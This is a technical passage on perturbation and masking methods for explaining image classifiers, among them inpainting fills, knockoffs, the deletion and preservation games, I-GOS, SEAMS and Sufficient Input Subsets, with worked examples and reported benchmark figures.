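The random masks contain only zeros and ones because an inpainter requires each pixel to be marked as either missing or present, and a mask value of 0.4 does neither. When Chang and colleagues added the inpainter to Fong and Vedaldi's search, they had to choose a cut-off for the fractional values, and the maps changed greatly depending on their choice.

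Chang and colleagues compared six ways of filling the removed region on 50,000 photographs, using a score that is lower when the classifier still recognises a smaller crop. The strongest inpainter scored −0.021, against 0.766 for blur and 0.836 for the mean colour. But that inpainter was the worst of the six at locating the whole object, with an error of 57.0% against 53.1% for the mean colour. They had expected something like this, because their maps mark a few informative pixels while the human-drawn boxes surround entire objects.

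Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainter to three existing methods: the sliding patch, LIME and a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion search. Covering an area outside the object's box with a large grey patch changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, while covering it with an inpainted patch changed it by only 0.04. Inpainting reduced the error in locating objects from 41.9% to 38.95% for the sliding patch and from 28.05% to 26.55% for LIME. For the deletion search, which had used blur, the error fell only from 24.4% to 24.03%, so blur had worked nearly as well as inpainting.

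They also found that their inpainter works better for deletion than for preservation. A deletion method usually leaves a hole surrounded by scenery, the kind of gap the inpainter was trained to fill. A preservation method keeps the object, so the inpainter has to generate a whole new background. Given only a bird, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. A small region could then appear sufficient for the prediction because the inpainter had copied its evidence across the image. FIDO is vulnerable to this problem because Chang and colleagues used the preservation version for most of their experiments, after seeing more artifacts in the deletion maps.

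### When the generator redraws the evidence

Even a perfect inpainter can put back the evidence that was removed, because it fills the region with whatever the rest of the image makes likely.

Suppose a model uses only the left lung. Its pneumonia score is 0.9 if the left lung has an opacity and 0.1 if not. In the population, 95% of patients with an opacity in the right lung also have one in the left. If an X-ray shows both and a grey patch over the left opacity has no side effects, the score drops to 0.1, and the opacity gets a credit of 0.8. An inpainter fills the region using the rest of the image, including the right lung, so it redraws the left opacity 95% of the time. The average score is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The credit is only 0.04, so the map barely shows the one feature that the model uses.

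Inpainting can make the right lung look important even though the model uses only the left. If a preservation method keeps only the right lung, the inpainter redraws the opacity in the left lung 95% of the time and the score is 0.86, so the right lung counts as sufficient. To lower the score substantially, a deletion method has to remove both opacities, because the inpainter otherwise usually redraws the left one. If 20% of patients with otherwise similar X-rays have a left opacity, removing both drops the score to 0.26. The deletion map therefore marks both lungs.

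Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) note in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* that redundant pixels get no importance when a generator can predict them from the others. They propose filling the removed region with knockoffs, which come from a statistical method for choosing relevant variables. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that meets two conditions. It carries no information about the label beyond what the original variables carry, and swapping any of the originals with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. Within these limits, the knockoff should resemble the original as little as possible.

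To make knockoffs, they used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and redraws it from that code. Working one pixel at a time, they set the pixel to zero, passed the image through the network, and used the redrawn value as that pixel's knockoff. They tested the result only on handwritten digits. In pairs such as 3 and 8, the knockoff maps tended to mark the whole strokes that would turn one digit into the other, while ordinary inpainting often marked just a few pixels at the ends or curves. In the main preservation test, however, the knockoff maps scored best for 0, 3 and 8, while ordinary inpainting scored best for most other digits. Some knockoffs were just another example of the same digit, so the map did not show what to change.

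The swapping condition prevents knockoffs from solving the problem in the two-lung example. Among patients with a right-lung opacity, the knockoff of the left lung must contain an opacity as often as the real left lung does, 95% of the time. Even if every clear knockoff went to a patient whose real left lung had an opacity, only 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, of those patients would get one. The average credit for the left opacity would be at most 0.8 × 0.053 = 0.042, hardly more than with the inpainter. If the two lungs always matched, the knockoff would be an exact copy and the credit would be zero.

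### Two questions about a missing region

The inpainter's result for the two lungs looks like a mistake, but it is the right answer to a different question. With a fixed fill, one asks how the model behaves when someone alters part of its input. If $x_S$ stands for the kept pixels and $r$ for the fill, the answer is $f(x_S, r)$. With conditional sampling, one asks what the kept pixels imply about the output:

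$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The conditional expectation is the model's average output over all images that share the kept pixels, weighted by how common those images are. Keeping the right lung gives a high average, whether or not the model uses that lung.

Covert and colleagues use the laws of probability to argue for conditional sampling. A classifier's output estimates the probability of a label given the whole image. Once the distribution of images is fixed, the probability given only part of the image must be the average of the whole-image probabilities over all possible completions, each weighted by its probability given the kept part. They prove that no other way of removing features is consistent with that distribution. A grey fill is consistent only with a distribution in which the missing pixels are always grey. They also show that replacing features by their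 average approximates conditional sampling if the features are independent and the model is linear, but they add that both conditions rarely hold.

The proof assumes that the model's output for a partial image is a probability given partial knowledge of the image. Someone who wants to know which pixels the model responds to can reject that assumption, and the proof then gives them no reason to avoid filling the removed region with a fixed value.

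Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) accept both questions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and argue that the choice depends on the application. They used tabular data and Shapley values, which credit each feature with the average of what it adds over every order in which the features could be added. In one test, they trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index, which the model did not use, got no credit when they broke the links between features. It did get credit when they sampled conditionally, because it is correlated with features the model used.

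Their second example was a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. They ranked each applicant's features by both methods, then set the top features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that ignored correlations. This was almost inevitable, because changing a feature the model does not use has no effect on its output. Still, this is the relevant test for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

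For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Conditional sampling found more of the 40 true genes because it spread credit to correlated genes the model had not used. They conclude that it is best to be true to the model for most uses of explainable AI, and to the data for discovery. The two approaches agree when the features are independent, but neighbouring pixels are almost never independent.

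A hospital checking whether a network relies on the left lung in X-rays should alter that lung and keep the generator from restoring the opacity. A researcher who wants to know which signs occur with a high score can let the generator use everything it has learned. In terms of the toy models, conditional sampling is closer to measuring whether a region is informative about the output than whether the model uses it.

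### Healthy-looking tissue

For medical images, one compromise is to replace the region with plausible tissue that shows no disease. Uzunova and colleagues (2019) applied Fong and Vedaldi's method to medical images using variational autoencoders, in a paper that Agarwal and Nguyen list among the method's extensions.

A generator can learn to draw healthy tissue by training only on scans of healthy people. In the two-lung example, this generator would fill the left lung with clear tissue even if the right lung showed an opacity, because its training scans contained no disease from which it could learn to infer one lung's opacity from the other's. The left-lung model's score would drop to 0.1, as it does with an ideal grey patch, but without a square hole in the image, and the right lung would get no credit.

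Replacing a region with generated healthy tissue tests whether the model would still predict the disease if that part of the patient looked healthy. This is a natural question for a doctor, but the method can miss features the model uses. If the model relies on a hospital's printed marker in the corner of the X-ray, and the healthy scans carry the same marker, the generator may redraw it, and the method will then assign it no importance. The method also explains little when the model predicts "healthy", since replacing healthy tissue with more healthy tissue should not change the output.

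## Finding the smallest region whose removal changes the prediction

Fong and Vedaldi turned the search for a necessary region into an optimisation problem, which they called the "deletion game". The goal is to find the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the probability of a chosen class.

### The objective

Let $x_m$ be the image that results from applying the mask $m$ to the image $x$, and let $p_c(x_m)$ be the probability that the network then gives to class $c$. The deletion game looks for the mask that minimises

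$$\lambda \sum_u \bigl(1-m(u)\bigr) + p_c(x_m).$$

The sum measures how much of the image the mask removes, since $1-m(u)$ is 0 where the mask keeps the image and 1 where it removes it. The other term is the probability that remains after the removal. Without the sum, the mask could remove the whole image without penalty. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of this penalty.

Suppose that the mask has 784 cells, $\lambda$ is 0.0001 and the original probability is 0.9. Removing the best 50 cells lowers the probability to 0.1, so the objective falls from 0.9 to 0.005 + 0.1 = 0.105. Removing another 100 cells lowers the probability only to 0.08, but the objective still falls, because the penalty for removing cells rises by 0.01 and the probability falls by 0.02. If $\lambda$ were 0.001, the penalty would rise by 0.1 and the search would leave those 100 cells in the image.

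Fong and Vedaldi set the weight on the area penalty to 0.0001 by default and 0.001 in some tests, so the size of a marked region depends partly on that choice. Singh and Namboodiri (2024) object in *Saliency as a Schedule* that such weights need tuning for each dataset. They drop the area penalty and instead optimise a ranking of the pixels, scoring masks of 20 different sizes taken from that ranking. However, they measured the method's performance only on images of 32 × 32 pixels.

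The objective also doesn't define when the prediction has changed. The search keeps lowering the probability as long as the drop outweighs the penalty for removing more of the image, so it can remove more than the smallest necessary region, or less if $\lambda$ is too high. *On Thin Ice* (2025), which applies deletion to an object detector, does set a threshold, editing small segments of the image until the detector's confidence falls below 0.5.

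The preservation game differs in one line of algebra. It replaces $1-m(u)$ with $m(u)$ and reverses the sign of the probability:

$$\lambda \sum_u m(u) - p_c(x_m).$$

The preservation method penalizes the pixels that stay and searches for a mask that raises the probability instead of lowering it. In their supplement, Fong and Vedaldi judged the deletion maps better. They explain that an image always contains some evidence that a mask can delete, but a mask may be unable to raise a low score without creating artifacts.

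### The search

The title of the 2017 paper refers to "black boxes", but the search needs the derivative of the network's output, which an outsider usually can't obtain. For most of their tests, Fong and Vedaldi used GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and replaced the removed regions with blur. The mask has 28 × 28 cells, and each cell corresponds to 8 × 8 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. The search works as follows:

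1. Find the smallest disc in the centre of the image whose removal causes at least 99% of the drop that blurring the whole image would cause. Start with a mask that removes this disc, or the whole image if no disc is large enough.
2. Enlarge the mask to the size of the image and smooth it with a blur 5 pixels wide.
3. Shift the image at random by up to three pixels, blur the parts that the mask removes, and run the network.
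4. Pass back through the network to calculate how a small change in each of the 784 cells would affect the objective.
5. Adjust all the cells with Adam, a version of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each number, and keep the values between 0 and 1.

Steps 2 to 5 run 300 times.

Fong and Vedaldi also tried starting with everything kept, everything removed or random values, but the disc worked best. Keeping everything is probably a poor start because of saturation. When an X-ray shows two signs of pneumonia and either is enough for the prediction, the gradient is close to zero. If the starting disc covers both signs, the search only has to restore the cells that don't matter, much like the greedy search that starts with every region removed.

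Gradient descent stops at a mask that no small change can improve, but the region it selects may not be the smallest one whose removal changes the prediction. The final mask can also depend on the starting mask.

### Artifacts of the optimisation

The plain objective accepts any small change that lowers the probability, whether or not it hides the object. Researchers had already shown that faint, carefully chosen noise can make a network misclassify an image, and a mask with a separately adjustable value for each of 50,176 pixels can produce similar patterns. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask formed swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, which used a constant colour as the replacement, it made sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole. Both masks lowered the probability without showing what the original prediction depended on.

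They therefore changed the objective to

$$\lambda_1 \sum_u \bigl(1-m(u)\bigr) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[p_c(x^\tau_M)\bigr],$$

where $M$ is the enlarged mask and $x^\tau$ is the image shifted by a random amount $\tau$. The new sum, called total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring cells. Fong and Vedaldi set $\lambda_2$ to 0.01 and $\beta$ to 3. If one row of the mask jumps from 0 to 1 between two cells, the jump costs 0.01 × 1³ = 0.01. If it rises in four equal steps, the cost is 0.01 × 4 × 0.25³ = 0.000625, one sixteenth as much. Swirls and speckles contain many abrupt changes, so they become expensive, while smooth blobs remain cheap.

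The random shift, or jitter, discourages patterns that lower the probability only when they line up exactly with certain pixels. The coarse mask reduces the number of values to optimise from 50,176 to 784. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes low resolution and blurring as ways to limit the optimiser's degrees of freedom.

Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their maps were poor when the object was very small, and they blamed the penalties on area and roughness. A small nodule on a chest X-ray could cause the same problem. The penalties also don't guarantee a mask without artifacts. The search that marked the sky used their default values of $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\beta$, so a smoothness penalty of that strength did not prevent artifacts when the replacement was a constant colour.

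### What the masks showed

In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask removed a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi checked this by blurring each object by hand, and blurring the spoon lowered the probability of that label more. They suggest that the training photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. This seemed to be true of the images they looked at, though they give no count. A person might not have thought to test the spoon.

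They also compared their map of a truck with one from contrastive excitation backprop, a method that sends a signal back from the class score and subtracts the signal for competing classes. This method highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box chosen from the learned mask lowered it greatly, so the bumper was not necessary for the prediction. Because softmax classes compete, the rise may mean the bumper had supported another class.

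In a larger test, Fong and Vedaldi measured how small a region each method could find. For a range of cut-offs, they drew the tightest box around the strongest part of each heat map, blurred the box and recorded the drop in probability. Their method needed the smallest boxes on average to suppress the class by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. However, it had an advantage because they had optimised its masks for blur on the same network. A single box also summarises two separate signs poorly, since it has to include everything between them.

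On many animal pictures, the masks seemed to remove faces more than feet. To test this, Fong and Vedaldi used 3,558 images from 76 animal classes in which people had marked the positions of eyes and feet. They averaged the mask in a 5 × 5 window around each point, where a lower value means more removal. The mask removed more at the eyes than at the feet in all 76 classes, but the ratio of the average value at the feet to that at the eyes varied widely, from 3.82 for tigers to 1.07 for bison. Position may explain part of the effect, because the search starts from a disc in the centre and feet are often near the bottom.

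The method did badly in the pointing game, which checks whether the strongest point of a heat map lies on the named object. On about 20,000 photographs of everyday scenes, its point was on the object 37.49% of the time, compared with 50.95% for contrastive excitation backprop, the best method, and 27.93% for always choosing the centre of the image. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected the method to be competitive, because the deletion game is meant to find a minimal part of the object or a misleading cue such as the spoon. A point on the spoon counts as a miss even if the network depends on the spoon.

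This reason does not explain the whole gap. Fong and Vedaldi also blurred discs of random size and position, kept the 10% of discs that lowered the score most, and chose the centre of the smallest. This crude search also looks for a small region whose removal suppresses the class, yet it scored 42.31%. They concluded that the principle is sound "even if our implementation struggles on this task".

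### I-GOS

Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, kept the objective but changed how the search chooses its direction. An ordinary gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the current mask. Their method, I-GOS, averages the gradients at points on a straight path between the current mask and a mask that removes everything:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial s_c\bigl(x_{(k/K)m}\bigr)}{\partial m},$$

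where $s_c$ is the class score and $K$ is usually 20. At $k=10$, for example, every mask value is half its current value.

The toy network that illustrated saturation shows why this helps. Its ordinary gradient is zero when both inputs equal 1. If both inputs shrink together, their sum drops below the limit of 1 once each is less than 0.5, and the gradient is then positive. The average gradient over the path is therefore positive for both inputs, so the search can begin to remove both. This lets I-GOS start from the untouched image, without a disc.

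The penalties keep their ordinary gradients. At each step, I-GOS starts with a large change and shrinks it until the objective falls enough. It also adds random noise to the images along the path to further guard against artifacts. The search took 13 steps on average. For a full-resolution mask, I-GOS took 6.07 seconds per image, compared with 17.03 seconds for the 2017 method.

Qi and colleagues also compared the final value of the objective, which is a fair test because both methods minimise the same function. With 28 × 28 masks, I-GOS reached a lower value than the 2017 search at all three penalty settings they tried. At the weakest setting it reached 0.2241, compared with 0.3349 for the 2017 search. The 2017 search had therefore been stopping at masks that did not minimise the objective.

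They tested the maps on 5,000 photographs with two scores. The deletion score is the average class probability as pixels are removed in the order of their ranking in the map, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average class probability as pixels are restored to a blurred image in the same order, so higher is better. The table gives the results for VGG19, another convolutional network.

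| Method | Deletion, 224 × 224 mask | Insertion, 224 × 224 mask | Deletion, 28 × 28 mask | Insertion, 28 × 28 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 deletion game | 0.0482 | 0.4158 | 0.1056 | 0.5335 |
| I-GOS | 0.0336 | 0.5246 | 0.0899 | 0.5701 |
| I-GOS without total variation | 0.0308 | 0.3712 | 0.0841 | 0.5181 |
| I-GOS without added noise | 0.0559 | 0.4194 | 0.0872 | 0.5634 |

Dropping the total-variation penalty gives the best deletion scores in the table but much worse insertion scores. Removing the selected pixels strongly suppressed the class, but adding them did little to restore it, as one would expect if the mask was creating artifacts. A low insertion score does not prove this, since a region can be necessary without being sufficient. But the network was the same in every row, so the change in scores came from the search. The insertion score drops less with the 28 × 28 mask, which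 suggests that a coarse grid already prevents many of the artifacts.

I-GOS usually fails when the network's confidence is below 0.01 or when the prediction is wrong. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where a doctor may most want an explanation of an error.

### Drawing the map in one pass

More recent methods can avoid a separate search for each image. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) introduces AHA, which trains a second network to produce the heat map in a single pass. The training loss is the deletion score minus the insertion score. Both scores require sorting the image's regions by importance, but a sorted order changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. AHA replaces the sorted order with a soft one, in which a region can be, for example, 70% in first place and 30% in second.

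They tested AHA on 50,000 photographs with a vision transformer and averaged the results over black, grey and blurred replacements. Its deletion score was 0.1381, compared with 0.2858 for Grad-CAM, a class-activation map that takes its weights from gradients. The best competing method scored 0.1420 and took 1.167 seconds per image, while AHA took 0.016 seconds. Three extra gradient steps on each image improved AHA's score to 0.1215 but raised the time to 0.547 seconds. These scores are not comparable with those from the I-GOS tests, which used different networks and replacements. Even allowing for faster hardware, AHA is much faster than the 2017 method, which took 17 seconds.

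AHA's deletion score is low partly because AHA was trained on that measure, although Schinagl and colleagues report gains on other measures too. AHA also has to be trained again for each new classifier.

Artifacts are still a problem. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels could exploit weaknesses of the classifier, so AHA ranks the squares of a grid during training. The grid has between 7 and 28 squares per side, and its size and position change at random. A penalty also discourages isolated peaks in the map. These measures closely resemble the coarse mask, jitter and smoothness penalty of 2017.

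### Lost evidence or a strange edit

A deletion mask shows what the model relied on only if the score fell because the edit removed evidence. The score may instead have fallen because the edit was strange, as happened with the swirls on the cup.

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised masks to raise the score of a class, with no penalty for roughness. When they applied the method to completely black images, five convolutional networks predicted the requested class for 92.8% to 100% of the targets. A mask blends an image with a replacement, so the mask's own pattern can supply the evidence. When they disabled the internal channels that had supported the original prediction for a normal photograph, the unpenalised masks kept about 80% of their insertion score, while maps from established methods kept 36% to 46%.

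Zhang and McMillan showed this for insertion but not for deletion. But a search that can draw evidence for a chosen class could presumably also draw evidence for a rival class, which would lower the softmax probability of the predicted class. Their results suggest that smoothing helps. Extremal Perturbation, a later method from Fong, Vedaldi and a colleague that uses smooth masks, kept only 37% to 41% of its score.

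Even a smooth outline can carry evidence, however. Wang, Yong and colleagues (*Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, 2025) optimised plain shapes on a black background, each described by a few dozen coefficients. With enough coefficients, most of the seven networks they tested recognised over 96% of 1,000 categories from these shapes alone. They also used such shapes as masks in the deletion game. Blacking out the teeth and dorsal fin of a great white shark, 26.17% of the image, changed the prediction to "hammerhead". Blacking out a boxer's face, 11.49% of the image, changed it to "basenji", another breed of dog. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on a few local features, but their first experiment leaves open the possibility that the outline of the black patch added evidence for the new prediction.

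One of Fong and Vedaldi's tests responds to the general objection. They took masks learned with blur, smoothed them further, and thresholded them at 20 different levels, so that each pixel was either fully kept or fully removed. The masks also worked when noise or a constant colour replaced the blur. A delicate pattern that depended on blur should not have worked after both the simplification and the change of replacement.

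This is good evidence that most of the masks did not depend on one kind of edit. It does not establish that the probability fell because the masks removed evidence. Noise and constant colours can disrupt a prediction even when they cover irrelevant parts of an image, as the grey patches did in Agarwal and Nguyen's freight-car photograph. To rule this out, one would have to show that masks of the same size and shape lower the probability much less when placed elsewhere in each photograph. Fong and Vedaldi report no such comparison for this test. Their test with boxes partly addresses the problem, since other methods' boxes had to be larger to have the same effect, but it used only blur.

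Comparing a heat map with random removal matters because the heat map can do worse. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of diseased leaves, removing pixels in the order given by two heat-map methods led to deletion scores of 0.356 and 0.340 on 200 images, where lower is better. Removing pixels in random order scored 0.225. *AgroVisNet* attributes this to the leaf filling most of the picture, with the evidence spread across it, so much of the evidence remains after a compact region is removed. Random removal also scatters small holes over the whole leaf, which may disturb the network more than one large hole would. The comparison masks therefore need the same shape as well as the same area.

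The outline of the mask stays the same whether the replacement is blur, noise or a constant colour. If the outline itself suggests another category, it could affect the prediction in all three cases. Smoothing the masks makes elaborate outlines less likely but may not prevent this, because the shapes found by Wang and colleagues were smooth too.

Fong and Vedaldi also ran an experiment on images where the cause of the prediction was known. They added faint noise to 5,000 photographs to make the network misclassify them, so the wrong labels depended on the noise. When they applied deletion masks for the wrong labels, the network returned to its original prediction 40.64% of the time. An edit that only disrupted the wrong prediction would probably not restore the original one so often. However, blur destroys fine noise wherever it is applied, so blurring a different region of the same size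 might have worked too.

A better replacement for the removed region would weaken the objection. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which studies networks that recognise AI-generated pictures, fills the region with the matching pixels of a paired source image. This avoids the unnatural edit but requires a second picture that differs only in the relevant way. A hospital might have one if it had X-rayed the same patient before the illness, although someone would first have to align the two images.

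## Finding the smallest region that preserves the prediction

In Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, the size of the kept region depends on the weight of the area penalty. Sufficient Input Subsets, a greedy method, instead sets a threshold for the score, while extremal perturbations fix the area and search for the region of that size with the highest score. SEAMS, from July 2026, penalizes size again but changes how the mask and the replacement work. Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA) also aims to preserve the prediction, but it adds noise inside the network instead of editing the image.

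### Sufficient Input Subsets

In *What made you do this?* (2018), Carter, Mueller and colleagues describe Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), a search that needs only the model's output. The user picks a threshold that the original image passes, such as a probability of 0.7. Each removed pixel takes its average value over the dataset. The search then works as follows:

1. Try removing each remaining pixel in turn, and remove the one whose loss leaves the highest score.
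2. Repeat until no pixels are left, and record the order.
3. Put the pixels back in reverse order, so that the last one removed returns first. Stop as soon as the score reaches the threshold. The restored pixels form a sufficient set.
4. Remove that set for good and start again with the other pixels. Stop when all the pixels that are left, taken together, fall below the threshold.

In Model 1, either A or B is enough to keep the score above the threshold of 0.5. Removing any one region leaves the score at 0.9, so the search has to break a tie. If it removes A first, it removes C next, because removing B would lower the score to 0.1. B is therefore the first region to return, and it restores the score by itself. The search then repeats on A and C and finds A. C alone scores 0.1, so the search ends with two sufficient sets, B and A. For Model 2, which needs both A and B, the search returns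 the pair as a single set.

Step 2 continues to the last pixel even if the score drops early. This helps with Model 4, whose score is 0.9 when an odd number of regions is present. Removing A lowers the score to 0.1, but then removing B raises it back to 0.9. SIS therefore finds C, whereas a greedy search that stopped at the first drop would return all three regions.

However, step 4 then ends the search too soon. With C removed, A and B together score 0.1, although each would be sufficient alone. Carter and colleagues call the collection complete because the remaining pixels together can't produce the prediction, but the search may still have missed sufficient regions. It also misses sets that share a feature, as in Model 3.

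Removing any single pixel from a set found by SIS provably takes the score below the threshold. Removing several pixels at once might not, so the set may not be minimal, and it need not be the smallest.

SIS is slow on large images. A 299 × 299 photograph has 89,401 pixels, and finding one set takes about four billion runs of the network. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues introduced a faster version that ranks the pixels by their gradients and removes 100 at a time. It processes a batch of 32 photographs in one to two minutes.

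### Extremal perturbations

The 2017 objective adds up a score, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fix the area and the smoothness in advance and optimise only the score. For an image with $N$ pixels and a kept share $a$, they look for

$$m_a = \underset{m:\ \sum_u m(u) = aN}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ s_c(x_m),$$

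where $s_c$ is the class score before the softmax and blur replaces the removed pixels. They repeat the search for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and select the smallest area whose score is at least that of the original image.

To hold the area constant, the method sorts the mask values from low to high and penalises their squared differences from an ideal list. For a mask of ten pixels and an area of 20%, the ideal list is eight zeros followed by two ones. A mask with seven zeros and the values 0.4, 0.6 and 1 has the right total, but it differs from the ideal list by 0.4 in two places, so its penalty is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The penalty therefore also pushes each pixel towards being fully kept or fully removed. As in the 2017 method, the penalty has a weight, but here the weight is so large that its exact value hardly matters.

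The mask is smooth because each pixel takes approximately the largest nearby value from a coarse grid, after each value is reduced according to its distance from the pixel. An ordinary blur would also smooth the mask, but it would flatten the peaks and leave few pixels fully kept.

The selected area is an upper limit on the area of the smallest smooth mask that reaches the original score, because gradient descent can miss the best mask and the method tries only six areas. For example, if the 20% mask reaches the score and the 10% mask does not, a 12% mask may still reach it.

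The threshold affects how many signs of a disease the region has to cover. Suppose an X-ray without any sign of pneumonia has a score of −2 and each of two signs adds 3. Both signs together give a score of 4, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.98. One sign gives a score of 1, or a probability of 0.73. One sign is therefore enough for a threshold of 0.7, but a method that requires the full original score, as extremal perturbations do, has to keep both.

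A kept region can also score higher than the whole image. In a photograph of a porcupine, Fong and colleagues exceeded the original score by keeping only about 15% of the picture. They also found that, for areas below the selected one, larger masks scored at least as high as smaller ones in 98.45% of photographs. This is weaker than the monotonicity that Kelly and Chockler discuss, because it compares only the best masks of each size. If the check used the same six areas, any photograph whose selected area was 5% or 10% passed automatically, since it had no two smaller areas to compare.

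### SEAMS

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, let the search choose the area. Their method, SEAMS, learns a positive number $v(u)$ for each pixel and a budget $\alpha$, and computes the mask as

$$m(u) = \min\left(1,\ \alpha\,\frac{v(u)}{\bar v}\right),$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the numbers over the image. Take four pixels with the numbers 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and a budget of 0.3. The average is 1.5, so the mask values are 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the first number rises to 10, the mask values become 1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The pixels compete for the budget, which drives most of them towards 0 or 1.

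Each step of the search does the following:

1. Make a distorted copy of the image by rotating, warping and recolouring it, and a heavily blurred copy.
2. Combine the original, the distorted copy and the blurred copy. A fully removed pixel becomes a mixture with a share $\alpha$ of the distorted copy and $1-\alpha$ of the blurred one.
3. Crop, rotate and recolour the result slightly at random, and run the network.
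4. Take the squared difference between this output and the output for the original image, and add $2\alpha$.
5. Adjust the numbers and the budget to reduce the total.

The standard search takes 2,000 steps and averages over four distorted copies at each step. It can preserve either a class probability or one of the network's internal descriptions of the image. For a class probability, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.01 to the total, as much as raising the budget by 0.005, so the search favours very small masks. Over ten photographs, the final budget for a class probability averaged 0.017 on ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer.

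With a budget that low, more than 98% of the replacement is blur, so the distorted copy contributes little by the end. The regions can depend heavily on the blur. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept the same masks but replaced everything else with grey, the average class probability fell from 0.934 to 0.682. For a coucal (a bird), it fell from 1.000 to 0.261, so that mask is sufficient with blur but not with grey.

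SEAMS was compared with other methods by keeping the top 10% of pixels and filling in the rest with ROAD, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. On ViT-B/16, a larger transformer, the average probability of the target class was 74.2% for SEAMS, 56.4% for DAVE, the next best method, and 23.7% for extremal perturbations.

Part of this gap may come from the shape of the masks, because scattered missing pixels are easier to restore from their neighbours than one large hole. This puts smooth masks at a disadvantage in such a test. In a smaller test on ViT-S/16, SEAMS kept 58.8% of the class probability, while a random 10% of the pixels kept 51.6% and a box in the centre kept only 13.5%.

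Increasing the optimisation from 50 to 500 steps made the masks sparser and lowered this score from 79.6% to 73.1% on 100 photographs. A sparse mask gives most pixels a value near zero, so it barely ranks them, but the test still keeps 10% of the image. The lower score therefore does not show that the longer search found a worse sufficient region.

Masks from five runs with different random seeds had an average correlation of about 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the network and the chosen output. This agreement does not rule out other regions that would also preserve the prediction, because every run starts from the same uniform mask and only the random edits to the image differ, according to the published pseudocode.

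Masks for ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, correlated at only 0.27 to 0.33, about the same as masks for a trained network and a copy with random weights (0.28). Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two architectures rely on different evidence. But a mask made for ViT-S/16 kept 53.6% of the class probability on ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with 43.9% for random pixels, so the masks partly transfer between networks.

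They also applied SEAMS to retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of preterm babies in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the retina and can cause blindness. The photographs came from a private hospital collection covering 243 patients. In the published examples, the masks follow the course and width of the vessels and the boundary of the retinal area that contains them. The paper does not report how often the masks marked such structures, so these examples only illustrate clinical relevance.

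They measured how well the network kept its prediction on this collection as they removed pixels from least to most relevant. SEAMS scored 65.89, where higher is better, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, scored 62.79. The difference was not statistically significant, although SEAMS did significantly better than four other gradient-based methods.

### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

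A search over single pixels can return scattered dots instead of a recognisable object. In a 2020 paper, Carter and colleagues ran SIS on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes such as ship and bird. They looked for sets of pixels that gave three convolutional networks at least 99% confidence. The average set covered 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or around 22 to 26 pixels, and looked like noise. They call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier finds strong evidence in a region that means nothing to people.

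They then kept the 5% of pixels that SIS removed last from each image (about 51 pixels) and blanked the rest. As a control, they kept a random 5% instead. They tested the original networks on both kinds of image and trained new networks on them from scratch. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Network | Original, whole image | Original, SIS pixels | Original, random pixels | Retrained, SIS pixels | Retrained, random pixels |
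|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The original networks' high accuracy on the SIS pixels follows almost directly from the search, which chose those pixels to preserve each network's own answer. The networks performed at chance level on randomly chosen pixels, so a mostly blank image does not produce the right answer by itself.

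Larger photographs gave similar results. Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needed an average of 9.1% of the image to reach 90% confidence. The chosen pixels lay mainly on the edge of the plate and the table for a pizza, and in the sky for a traffic light.

### A fault of the explanation or of the model

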